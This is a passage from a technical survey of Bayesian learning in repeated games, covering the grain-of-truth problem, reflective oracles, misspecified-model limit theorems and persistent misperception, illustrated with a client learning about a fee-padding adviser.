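Nachbar's proof uses what he calls an *evil twin*. For any deterministic client strategy, the translation property ensures that the set contains an adviser's strategy that pads whichever statement the client is about to leave unchecked. The client loses to this twin every time, and a client who learns to predict the adviser will foresee the losses, so the client's strategy was not a best response. A randomising strategy fails too, because it can be nearly optimal only if its deterministic companion is, and that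 companion also has an evil twin.

CS is a weak requirement. The set containing only "always A" and "always B" satisfies it, and so does the set of all strategies that a computer program could carry out, with or without coin flips. There are only countably many programs, so a player can give each a positive weight and learn to predict any of them. The theorem then implies that, in these games, at least one player has no near-best response that a program could compute. The 1997 paper had left largely open whether players could avoid this problem by randomising and settling for near-best responses, and the later paper showed that they cannot.

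Nachbar concedes that CS ignores payoffs, and that a prudent player might have good reason to leave some strategies out. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, develops this doubt by pointing out that some evil twins hurt the player who uses them. In a game where both players score only when they choose differently, the evil twin of "always heads" is also "always heads", so neither player ever scores. Players who optimise would never play this way, so they don't need to be able to learn it. Norman requires only that players learn to predict the play that their own near-best responses produce, proves that this is enough for convergence to an approximate equilibrium, and gives examples of coordination games where such learning is possible.

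Matching pennies still fails Norman's test, at least for impatient players, because the evil twin in that game is an opponent who plays well. A client may therefore have a way around Nachbar's theorem when the adviser shares the client's interests, but often won't when the adviser gains from the client's mistakes.

### Foster and Young's theorem

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young make no assumption about which strategies the players consider. They allow any prior and any rule for turning past actions into forecasts, Bayesian or otherwise.

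Their theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution over a narrow interval. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then repeat the game forever, optimise exactly, discount the future, and forecast from observed actions alone. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their next-round forecasts goes to zero, so occasional lapses don't count as failure. If the interval is narrow enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs at least one player never learns to predict, and play never comes close to equilibrium.

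The argument is easiest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both sides of the fees game forecast well and make definite choices. If the client is going to check A, the adviser foresees it and pads B, but the client foresees that and checks B instead. So at least one of them must be randomising. But an exact optimiser randomises only when two actions have equal expected values. Suppose catching a padded A statement is worth $a$ to the client, catching a padded B is worth $b$, and the client thinks A has a 48% chance of being padded and B has a 52% chance. A tie requires $0.48a = 0.52b$, so $a$ must be 13/12 of $b$. The forecast can depend only on the history, and there are countably many finite histories, so only countably many ratios of $a$ to $b$ can produce a tie. If the ratio is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that it is one of these is zero.

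Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might settle into elaborate conditional patterns that the other can predict. Foster and Young show that if both players in a nearly zero-sum game forecast well, neither expects to gain much. If one player's next choice were predictable, the other could gain more than that by exploiting it once and choosing at random from then on. So both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs from a set of probability zero.

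This result suggests that listing more motives may not fix the problem. Foster and Young consider players whose models include every possible payoff, with the correct distribution, and who update perfectly on it. They find that these players' forecasts are still wrong for almost every actual opponent. A client of this sort might say that A and B are equally likely to be padded, which could be true of advisers in general, even though this adviser, given his private payoffs, is certain to pad B. An outsider who only counted choices might miss the error. In the fixed-probability example above, for instance, the long-run shares of A and B do approach one half.

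The theorem depends on exact optimisation. Norman cites work by Noguchi, who constructed priors under which players converge to an approximate equilibrium if they only nearly optimise and their behaviour shifts smoothly as payoffs change. Foster and Young also show, as a corollary, that for players who optimise exactly in any finite game, the same failure has positive probability if the payoff disturbances are normally distributed.

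### Defining the grain-of-truth problem

Wyeth and colleagues look for a class of strategies $\mathcal{P}$ and a class of games $\mathcal{G}$ that fit together. From player $i$'s point of view, the game and the other players' strategies make up a single environment, written $\sigma_i^{\pi}$. The player's belief about it is a mixture $\xi_i$. The pair $(\mathcal{P},\mathcal{G})$ *contains a grain of truth* if, for every player, every game in $\mathcal{G}$ and every choice of the others' strategies from $\mathcal{P}$,

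$$\sigma_i^{\pi} \ll \xi_i \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^*_{\xi_i} \in \mathcal{P}.$$

The symbol $\ll$ stands for absolute continuity, and $\pi^*_{\xi_i}$ is some best response to the belief. The player's forecasts therefore merge with the truth, and the player's own strategy stays inside the class that the other players consider. Instead of absolute continuity, the *strong* version requires the belief to give the true environment a positive weight $w$, which restores the $\ln(1/w)$ bound on total surprise.

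A Nash equilibrium in which everyone is already certain of everyone else's strategy satisfies the definition but leaves nobody anything to learn. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight. Nachbar's theorem excludes the intermediate class of computable strategies in games like matching pennies. For example, if the client's and adviser's programs each try to predict the other by running its code, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

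### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a way around this regress in 2015. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Here a program asks whether another program $T$, given a history $x$, would choose action A with probability greater than a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. The oracle is *reflective* because $T$ may consult it too, so its answers have to be correct about programs whose behaviour depends on those same answers.

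This allows a version of the liar paradox. Leike and colleagues describe a program that asks the oracle whether it is more than 50% likely to choose A, then does the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always choose B and the answer would be false, and always saying no would fail in the same way. The oracle therefore says yes at random half the time. The program then chooses A exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. A player in matching pennies resolves the same circularity by choosing at random.

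Some programs run forever without choosing an action. The oracle assigns the missing probability to one action or another, and does so consistently for every program that queries it.

With the oracle, a player can estimate how likely any program is to choose A without having to run the program. The player asks about $p = 1/2$, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval about 0.001 wide. The regress doesn't arise because players don't simulate each other.

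The player can then work out the expected value of each action under a belief about the others, looking only as far ahead as discounting makes worthwhile. One difficulty remains, which is that no finite calculation can confirm an exact tie. Wyeth and colleagues get around it by scaling the values $V_A$ and $V_B$ to lie between 0 and 1 and writing a program that chooses A with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + V_A - V_B\right).$$

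The player asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half, and picks A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. The answer is certain to be yes if A is better and no if B is better. In a tie the answer may be random, but then either choice is a best response.

This procedure is a program that consults the oracle, so the best response belongs to the class of strategies that such programs can carry out. The programs form a countable list, and Wyeth and colleagues show that the class also contains a strategy that behaves like a mixture over the list, giving every member some weight. Each player uses this mixture as its belief about the others. The class therefore contains every computable strategy and best responses to beliefs over the class.

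### Known games and unknown games

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies to repeated games with known payoffs. If every player holds the mixture as a belief about each of the others and plays a best response, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with very impatient players, each player comes to choose A and B at random, about equally often. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, because a Bayesian always has a best response that involves no randomness. The players randomise because the oracle does when two actions tie.

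If players also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian may avoid an action forever because it might cause a permanent loss, and so never discover that it is safe. This is what happens to the client who never dares to request an audit. Their remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. A client who assigns 5% probability to "he would accept an audit" will act on it in about one period in twenty. If all players do this over the reflective class, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that each one is playing within $\varepsilon$ of a best response goes to 1, even if the players start out unaware that anyone else exists.

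"Best response" in this theorem means the best response available from the current situation onward. A client who has lost everything by experimenting with a bad adviser still satisfies the theorem by acting optimally from then on.

Leike and colleagues had already proved the Thompson sampling result in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, credit them with the first solution but say that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove the version for Bayesian players in known games. Leike and colleagues suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could be met but did not construct the beliefs needed, and they wrongly required the players to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues construct those beliefs, prove the result without that requirement, and extend the oracle from two symbols to any finite number.

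Both papers show that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of answers to each question that converges to the correct one, but without showing how close the current answer is. Leike and colleagues compare it to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. Their program builds tables of answers. At stage $k$, a table covers the first $k$ questions to a precision of $2^{-k}$, and the program checks it for contradictions by running the machines involved for $k$ steps. There are more than $10^{30}$ possible tables at stage 10, although the program only needs to search those that extend an earlier table it hasn't rejected. Nobody could run a client this way, so the result is best read as a proof that consistent mutual prediction is possible.

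### How the class escapes the impossibility theorems

The reflective class avoids Nachbar's theorem by lacking one of the properties the theorem assumes. The class is learnable and consistent, and it allows the translations from one player's actions to the other's. But it contains randomising strategies with no deterministic counterpart in the class, meaning one that only takes actions the randomising strategy gives positive probability. Suppose all the programs are numbered, and a strategy in round $t$ queries the oracle for the action program $t$ is likelier to take, then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs. If it is number 500, then in round 500 it takes an action that the contrary strategy gives probability zero.

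Foster and Young's impossibility theorem assumes that payoffs vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to the reflective class, which admits only payoffs that a program can compute. There are countably many of those, so payoffs can't be perturbed by an arbitrary real number. The oracle's answers about programs that never finish are also not fixed in advance, so they can be set to adjust the players' beliefs until two actions tie exactly. The impossibility would return if payoffs varied continuously.

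The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is harder to accept. Wyeth and colleagues say they don't see how to justify it in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. A manipulator has no obvious reason to share an oracle with its target. The assumption matters less if an ordinary program can compute the manipulator's strategy, because the class built on any reflective oracle contains all such strategies. A client using such a class would learn to predict any adviser whom an ordinary program could imitate.

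### Agents inside the world they predict

All these results assume *decoupled* players, whose own choices carry no information about what the others will choose. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *embedded* agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, an embedded agent can reason that its copy will choose as it does and therefore cooperate, whereas under standard game theory it should defect.

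With a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. To secure the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor as an alternative to the reflective oracle. It is a prediction method that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents who use the same method.

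The inductor gives more prior weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two agents that share much of their code have a shorter combined description than two unrelated ones, so an embedded agent initially expects others to resemble it. This is close to the prior that Vasil and colleagues attribute to people. The prior should help among similar agents, but an honest client with this prior would presumably be slow to suspect a dishonest adviser. Since the true universe still has positive weight, evidence can eventually correct the mistake.

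### Discarding a belief that predicts badly

A receiver could also give up the grain of truth and sometimes replace its belief instead of updating it. In Norman's (2012) *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity*, players update by Bayes' rule almost all the time, but a player whose belief is performing badly may replace it with one drawn at random. The draw must give some minimum probability to every neighbourhood of possible beliefs. Each player then plays a near-best response to the new belief. Norman proves that beliefs and strategies converge in probability to a Nash equilibrium, whatever beliefs the players began with.

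The proof relies on repeated chances. As long as play is not settling down, there is some small probability that all the players who need new beliefs will draw ones close to the same equilibrium, after which nobody has a reason to change again. The wait can be very long. For example, if each of two players has a 10% chance per period of abandoning a bad belief, and one new belief in a thousand is close enough, the chance that both succeed in the same period is about one in a hundred million.

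A strict Bayesian would object that anyone who expects to abandon a belief should have allowed for this in the prior. Norman replies that the theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young show how demanding this is, and cites Weinstein's result that someone who rarely abandons beliefs in this way risks only small losses from inconsistent bets.

It is less clear how players would know when to change. In the formal model, a player can change only if actual play fails a version of absolute continuity with respect to the player's belief, and that depends on the whole future of the game. Informally, Norman describes players who change after seeing something they had ruled out. A client who thinks the adviser makes mistakes at some unknown rate has ruled out no finite series of recommendations, so would never see such an event. The client would need a statistical test for patterns in the mistakes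 and would have to know which patterns to test for.

### A client with a short list

Suppose an adviser can pad a fee by \$100 on any visit, and the client can prevent this by paying \$10 for a check. The client believes that the adviser pads at some fixed unknown rate, initially considers all rates equally likely, and pays for a check whenever the predicted probability of padding is above 10%. After each visit the client learns whether the fee was padded, but too late to recover the money. The adviser knows all this and pads only when the client won't pay for a check.

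The adviser is honest for eight visits, by which time the forecast has fallen to $1/10$. He pads on the ninth visit. The forecast jumps to $2/11$, the checks resume, and he is honest again until visit 19, when the forecast is back down to $2/20$. He pads again on visits 29, 39 and so on. After 100 visits the client has paid \$900 for 90 checks that found nothing and lost \$1,000 to padding on the other ten visits. Checking every time would have cost \$1,000. The client's estimate of the padding rate is close to 10%, which is right on average but badly wrong on every visit, because the adviser pads exactly when the client doesn't check.

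The client could add this strategy to the list with a prior weight of one in a thousand. The forecast for the ninth visit would then be 10.8%, enough to trigger a check. But an adviser who knew about the addition would stay honest on the ninth visit, which would eliminate the new hypothesis, and then pad on the tenth, when the forecast would be $1/11$.

This client's list included the wish to pad fees from the start, but not an adviser who responds to whatever rule the client adopts. If the client adds such strategies one at a time, the adviser can keep switching to one that isn't on the list yet. The reflective class shows that a receiver's hypotheses can, in principle, include an opponent of this kind. A receiver who considers only a few motives, each with one or two typical patterns of behaviour, has no such guarantee. If the manipulator's strategy falls outside those patterns, the convergence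 theorems don't apply.

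## Limit theorems when every hypothesis is false

A client whose list of explanations leaves out the true one still updates after every visit. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the data come from a fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth as observations accumulate. If a single hypothesis fits best, the client becomes certain of it, even though it is false.

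### Why the best fit wins

Take two hypotheses, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let the observations be independent draws from the true distribution $P$. Each observation $x$ multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by $Q_1(x)/Q_2(x)$, so it adds $\ln Q_1(x) - \ln Q_2(x)$ to the logarithm of the odds. By the law of large numbers, the average of these additions approaches its expected value under $P$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{Q_1(x_i)}{Q_2(x_i)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{Q_1(x)}{Q_2(x)}\right] = D(P\,\|\,Q_2)-D(P\,\|\,Q_1).$$

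If $Q_1$ is closer to the truth, the right side is positive, and the log odds in favour of $Q_1$ grow without limit, by roughly that amount per observation. The argument does not require $P$ to be on the list. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sketches the proof this way for a finite list, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to hypothesis spaces that no finite number of parameters can describe.

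The prior odds add only a constant to the log posterior odds, so their effect fades as data accumulate. Ghosh (2025) points out in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* that the set of hypotheses that survive does not depend on the prior. That set can still change if the prior leaves out different hypotheses.

### The commission adviser in numbers

Suppose the commission now moves between the products. On each visit either A or B pays it, independently of earlier visits, and the adviser always recommends the one that pays. The client has never heard of commissions and starts out considering two explanations equally likely. Either the adviser picks at random, recommending A half the time, or he likes A and recommends it 80% of the time.

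Each recommendation of A multiplies the odds for "likes A" by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each recommendation of B multiplies them by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. If A pays the commission on 70% of visits, the divergences are

$$D(0.7\,\|\,0.5) = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082, \qquad D(0.7\,\|\,0.8) = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.028.$$

"Likes A" is closer by 0.054 nats per visit. After 100 typical visits, with 70 recommendations of A, the odds are $1.6^{70} \times 0.4^{30}$, or about 220 to 1 for "likes A". The client has attributed the recommendations to a taste in products, when the real motive is commissions.

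If A pays on 60% of visits instead, the divergence from "random" is 0.020 and from "likes A" 0.105. After 100 typical visits the odds are about 4,700 to 1 for "random", so this client attributes the effects of the same motive to noise. (A receiver of numerical reports can make a similar mistake by reading a steady bias as extra variance.) If $p$ is the share of visits on which A pays, the favoured hypothesis switches where $p\ln 1.6 + (1-p)\ln 0.4 = 0$, at $p \approx 66.1\%$. Moving $p$ across this threshold changes the client's conclusion even though the adviser's motive and strategy stay the same.

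Liang uses the same two hypotheses with a true rate of two thirds, just above the switch. The divergence is 0.049 nats for "likes A" and 0.057 for "random", so "likes A" is still favoured in the end, but chance variation in the recommendations would outweigh this small advantage for thousands of visits. Even at a true rate of 70%, about one client in five would see 66 or fewer recommendations of A in the first 100 visits and would lean towards "random". After 1,000 visits, only about three clients in a thousand would still lean that way.

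By then a typical client's odds for "likes A" are above $10^{23}$ to 1. Confidence grows although both hypotheses are wrong, because the odds only compare one with the other. In a version of a starker example from Liang, a client considers only "likes A, 80%" and "likes B, 80%", then hears A on 50 visits in a row. The odds for "likes A" reach about $10^{30}$ to 1, so the client grows increasingly confident that a fifth of future recommendations will be for B, even though the probability of such a run under that hypothesis is about one in 70,000.

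Adding the commission as a variable would make the recommendations fully predictable. If a regulator published which product paid a commission each day, every recommendation would have probability one under the hypothesis "recommends whatever pays". A client in the 70% case who gave this hypothesis a prior of one in a thousand would typically find it the most probable explanation after about 11 visits.

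Suspecting a commission would not be enough without the published list. The hypotheses "follows a commission that falls on A 70% of the time" and "likes A, 70%" would predict the same recommendations, so no number of reports would distinguish them.

### Ties and half-right models

If two hypotheses tie for the best fit, the posterior may never settle. In an example from Berk, the probability keeps moving among the best-fitting hypotheses forever. The client who considers only "likes A, 80%" and "likes B, 80%" is in this position if each product pays the commission half the time. Each recommendation multiplies or divides the odds by four, so the log odds follow a random walk. A lead of ten for one product, such as 55 to 45, is not unusual in 100 visits, but it gives odds of about a million to one. The client will often be almost certain that the adviser has a taste he doesn't have, and will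 switch between the two hypotheses again and again.

Knowing that a source is biased does not help much if the reader is certain of the wrong amount of bias. One of Liang's exercises concerns a news source that reports on whether the world is in state A or state B. The source receives signals, three quarters of which match the true state. It passes on every signal for A but turns a fixed share of the signals for B into reports of A. A reader knows that the source does this and is certain that the share is one half. If the true state is B and the source falsifies more than about 69% of the B signals, the reader takes the extra reports of A as evidence about the state and becomes certain of A.

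*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) applies Berk's theorem to a learner who watches an expert and assumes that the expert always acts optimally. The learner's posterior concentrates on the circumstances in which optimal behaviour would look most like what the expert did, so the expert's mistakes distort the learner's beliefs about the circumstances.

These results require the sender to keep behaving the same way. Ghosh cites later extensions to data that are not independent, but an adviser who times his lies according to the client's beliefs can change the client's best-fitting hypothesis every month.

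### Noise or a wrong model

A client might hope to notice a bad model from how surprising the reports are. The long-run average surprisal under a hypothesis $Q$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\ln Q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[-\ln P(x)]}_{\text{entropy of the source}} + \underbrace{D(P\,\|\,Q)}_{\text{gap}}.$$

The client observes only the total average surprisal. Part of this is the *entropy*, the average surprisal that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution, and the rest is the KL divergence.

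The client who believes "random" is the clearest case. That hypothesis gives each recommendation probability one half, so the surprisal is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on every visit, whatever the adviser does. This surprisal is all entropy if the adviser tosses a coin, and all gap if he always recommends A. If he follows a commission that falls on A 60% of the time, the entropy is 0.673 and the gap is 0.020. A receiver who looks only at total surprisal can't tell these advisers apart.

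Entropy also depends on what the receiver can see. For a client who has the published list of commissions, the adviser's recommendations have zero entropy, and any surprisal comes from the model.

Several other tests can separate noise from a wrong model. One compares the average surprisal with the average the hypothesis predicts. If "likes A, 80%" were true, the expected average would be 0.500. With 70 recommendations of A in 100 visits, the actual average is 0.639, about 2.5 standard deviations too high. This test cannot reject "random", because the predicted and actual surprisal are always equal under that hypothesis, though a count of recommendations would still show an excess of A.

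The client could also look for a better forecasting rule, perhaps one that uses the day of the week or the previous recommendation. No rule that uses the same information as $P$ can have a lower long-run average surprisal than the entropy. So if some rule consistently has a lower average surprisal than the client's hypothesis on new visits, part of the surprisal was due to the model. Failing to find such a rule proves little, because the client may not have thought of the right variable.

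Asking the same question twice on the same day takes less effort. If the client did this ten times, an adviser who picked at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of giving matching answers every time, whereas one who followed that day's commission would always give matching answers. Consistency alone would not reveal the motive, since an adviser with a fixed opinion about the day's market would be consistent too. To identify the motive, the client would have to change the incentive, for example by asking about two products that pay no commission.

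### When the receiver's choices shape the evidence

So far the adviser's reports have not depended on what the client does. Often they do, or the client's choices determine which outcomes the client gets to see. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's idea to this situation. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the receiver takes action $a$, let $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after that action, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ be the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. The misfit of $\theta$ is the weighted divergence

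$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\, D\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

A pattern of behaviour $\sigma$ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise $K(\sigma,\theta)$ and makes every action in $\sigma$ a best response. With several players, this must hold for each player. An action the receiver never takes has zero weight in $K$, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about it and still count as a perfect fit.

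Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Players who optimise exactly may be unable to reach some of these equilibria, but players who care only about the current round and make small mistakes that fade with time can converge to any of them.

In one of their examples, based on a story by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises, and then sees the student perform again. In truth the two performances are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and feedback has no effect. Her model leaves out *regression to the mean*, the tendency of a more ordinary result to follow an unusually good or bad one. She assumes the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of her feedback, plus noise. Students she praises have mostly been lucky and do worse next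 time, so the best-fitting hypothesis is that praise does harm and criticism helps.

She also dislikes giving undeserved feedback. If giving it lowers her payoff by twice the distance between the performance and the average, then in equilibrium she criticises everyone who scores less than about 0.88 standard deviations above average, or 81% of students. She believes that praise lowers the next performance by 1.43 standard deviations and that criticism raises it by 0.33. Acting on this belief has strengthened it, because she now praises only the luckiest students. Criticism seems better than praise by 1.76 standard deviations, but would have seemed better by 1.60 if she had criticised only below-average students. More teaching will never correct this belief, because every hypothesis in her model has the same fault.

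### Behaviour that never settles

Learning with a wrong model may not converge. For example, suppose an adviser can tell whether the client is checking the figures, and lies on 5% of visits when the client checks and on 40% when the client doesn't. The client assumes a fixed rate, either 5% or 40%, and checks only when 40% seems likely enough. After the client has checked for long enough, 5% fits the evidence better and the client stops. The adviser then lies more often, until 40% fits better and the client starts checking again. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which the client checks on about 63% of visits, and the client's belief keeps rising and falling around the point where checking becomes worthwhile.

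*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) makes predictions that hold whether or not behaviour converges. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within the set. The *Berk-Nash rationalizable* actions are the largest such set, and every action that a player takes infinitely often belongs to it. With finitely many actions, one can find this set by starting with all of them, removing those that are not optimal under any best-fitting belief, and repeating with the remainder. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same loop of best fits and best responses to AI models.

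For example, suppose the client also considers a lying rate of 80% and can bring a lawyer to each visit. Bringing the lawyer is worthwhile only at that rate, and with the lawyer present the adviser again lies 5% of the time. The 80% rate would fit better than 40% only if the adviser lied on more than 61% of visits overall, but no mixture of the three actions produces lies on more than 40%. Bringing the lawyer is therefore not rationalizable. A client who starts out thinking the 80% rate is likely may bring one for a while, but will eventually stop for good.

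In a variant of the example, the client has no lawyer but can leave the adviser. A client who leaves hears no more reports, so every hypothesis fits the later evidence equally well, including the 80% rate that drove the client away. The client therefore never gets evidence against that false belief, and leaving continues to look like the right choice.

### When a wrong model meets a rival

People do sometimes replace a whole theory. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studied an agent who uses one model at a time and keeps a rival in reserve. The agent compares the probability that each model, with its original prior, gave to all the data so far. It switches when the ratio of the rival's probability to the current model's, called the *Bayes factor*, exceeds some threshold above 1.

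Ba asked which wrong models can survive against every possible rival, including the true one. A model survives if, for some starting beliefs, there is a positive probability that the agent eventually uses it forever. The condition is that the model has a *self-confirming equilibrium* in which the agent can settle permanently. Like a subjective equilibrium, this requires correct beliefs only about the outcomes of actions the agent takes. A model with any lasting error about those outcomes would not survive against the true model, because the Bayes factor in favor of the true model would grow exponentially.

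The instructor's model would fail this test. In her equilibrium, the gap between her forecasts and the truth is about 0.26 nats per student. If someone offered her the true model and her threshold for switching were 100 to 1, she would typically adopt it after about 18 students.

Ba's example of a model that survives is extreme pessimism about the stock market. Pessimistic investors put their money somewhere safe and get the return they expected, so a rival theory of the market cannot forecast that return any better. Extreme optimists buy shares and gradually learn what the market is like. The client who left the adviser is in the pessimists' position. *Which misspecifications persist* finds a similar distinction when new models enter a population as mutations. Every self-confirming equilibrium resists these mutations, but they can overturn an equilibrium that depends on false beliefs about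 the actions people actually take.

Survival also requires the agent's initial beliefs to be concentrated near the equilibrium. If they are more spread out, Ba can always construct a rival that would make the agent abandon the model. On the other hand, Ba's agent never experiments to find out which model is better, and it already has the rival available. A client who has never heard of commissions has no rival to compare with "likes A". Considering every conceivable rival would also fail, because some would fit chance patterns in the data so well that the agent might abandon even the true model. The threshold therefore has to be high relative to the number of rivals.

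### The truth on the list, and still not learned

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) proved in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that a Bayesian learner can settle on a false belief even when its model is correct, because of how the learner chooses its actions.

The main example is a firm that chooses a level of advertising $x$ in each period and sees its sales, $y = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon$. The firm knows this equation is right and that the noise $\varepsilon$ is normal. It doesn't know its baseline sales $\alpha$ or the return on advertising $\beta$, and its prior is a normal distribution that rules out no values of either. Advertising costs $x^2/2$, so a firm that maximises current profit sets $x$ equal to its estimate of $\beta$, within the limits of its budget.

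Suppose the true baseline and the true return to advertising are both 10. A firm that believes the baseline is 19 and the return is 9 will advertise at level 9 and expect sales of $19 + 9 \times 9 = 100$. Actual sales average $10 + 10 \times 9 = 100$, so the firm sees nothing wrong. It overestimates the baseline and underestimates the return, and the two errors cancel at the advertising level it keeps choosing. A curve of false beliefs has this property, and each one is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

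One might expect the firm to escape, because its estimates keep changing a little and its advertising changes with them. To separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$, the firm needs variation in $x$. Let $D_t$ be the difference between the next level of advertising and the average of past levels. The next observation adds about $D_t^2$ to $V_t$, the precision of the firm's estimate of $\beta$, and it moves the estimate by an amount proportional to $D_t$. Since advertising follows the estimate,

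$$D_{t+1} \approx \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon_{t+1}}{V_t}\right) D_t .$$

The multiplier averages one, but multiplying repeatedly by such factors tends to shrink a number. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. Small differences in advertising give the firm little information, so its estimate changes less and its advertising then varies even less. Kaji and colleagues proved that the total information about $\beta$ stays finite, and that for almost every pair of true values the firm ends up with a wrong estimate with probability one.

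In a simulation of 2,000 such firms over 5,000 periods, all the firms started with the same prior, whose mean was at the true values, and differed only in their luck. By the end, 56% overestimated their baseline and 44% underestimated it. These mistakes can cost little. The firm that believes 19 and 9 earns 59.5 per period on average, against 60 for a firm that knows the truth.

The result covers any decision rule that responds smoothly to beliefs, as long as the action also responds to changes in belief that the data at the current action can't detect. A firm whose budget cap is below its estimate of $\beta$ fails to learn for a simpler reason, because it always spends at the cap and sees no variation. One exception is a decision maker that aims for a fixed target outcome. It may keep making adjustments large enough to learn the truth, and for some priors it almost certainly will.

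*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that the failure persists even when the firm values the future and so has more reason to experiment. This holds for every discount factor below one, so only an infinitely patient firm could justify learning everything. Once the firm's beliefs are concentrated enough, the information from a small experiment is worth too little to sustain the variation that learning needs. A firm that knows all this at the outset will still choose a policy that it expects never to reveal the truth.

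A client who decides how much money to place with an adviser has much the same problem. The client's returns depend partly on the client's own skill and partly on what the adviser adds. If the client relies on the adviser to nearly the same extent every year, the client can forecast total returns well while misjudging how much each contributes, and so may blame the adviser for the client's own failings or credit him with the client's own skill. These theorems assume a stable environment without strategic behaviour, which a scheming adviser would violate. They also assume that all the evidence comes from the learner's own choices. Outside variation could break the pattern, as it would if the adviser were sometimes away for months at a time.

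## Exact results for biased sources: bias read as noise

If an adviser reports numbers, and his errors follow a normal distribution, Berk's theorem gives exact formulas for what a client comes to believe about him. Suppose he names a figure for each product and the client later finds out what the product was worth. His errors have mean $b$ and variance $s^2$. The client is certain that the errors average zero, perhaps because the idea of a commission has never come up, and only has to learn how large they tend to be. The client settles on the variance $v$ that minimises the KL divergence, which here is

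$$D(v) = \tfrac12\left[\frac{s^2+b^2}{v} + \ln\frac{v}{s^2} - 1\right].$$

The minimum is at $v = s^2+b^2$. The client has measured the average squared error correctly but attributes all of it to carelessness. The precision the client assigns to the adviser therefore drops from $1/s^2$ to $1/(s^2+b^2)$. This is the one-source case of a theorem in *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025), which covers any number of sources.

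If $b$ and $s$ both equal 1, the adviser overstates on 84% of visits, while the client's fitted model predicts 50%. The remaining misfit is $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ nats per report.

### What lower trust is worth

Suppose the products' true worth has mean 0 and variance 1. A client who thinks the adviser's errors have mean zero and variance $v$ multiplies each report by $1/(1+v)$ to get an estimate. On average, the reports are too high by $b$, so the estimates are too high by $b/(1+v)$. The table uses $s^2 = 1$ and compares a client who keeps trusting the adviser as much as they would an unbiased one ($v=1$) with a client who learns the variance ($v = 1+b^2$).

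| True bias | Average error, trust fixed | Average error, variance learned | Mean squared error, trust fixed | Mean squared error, variance learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 25.5 | 0.99 |

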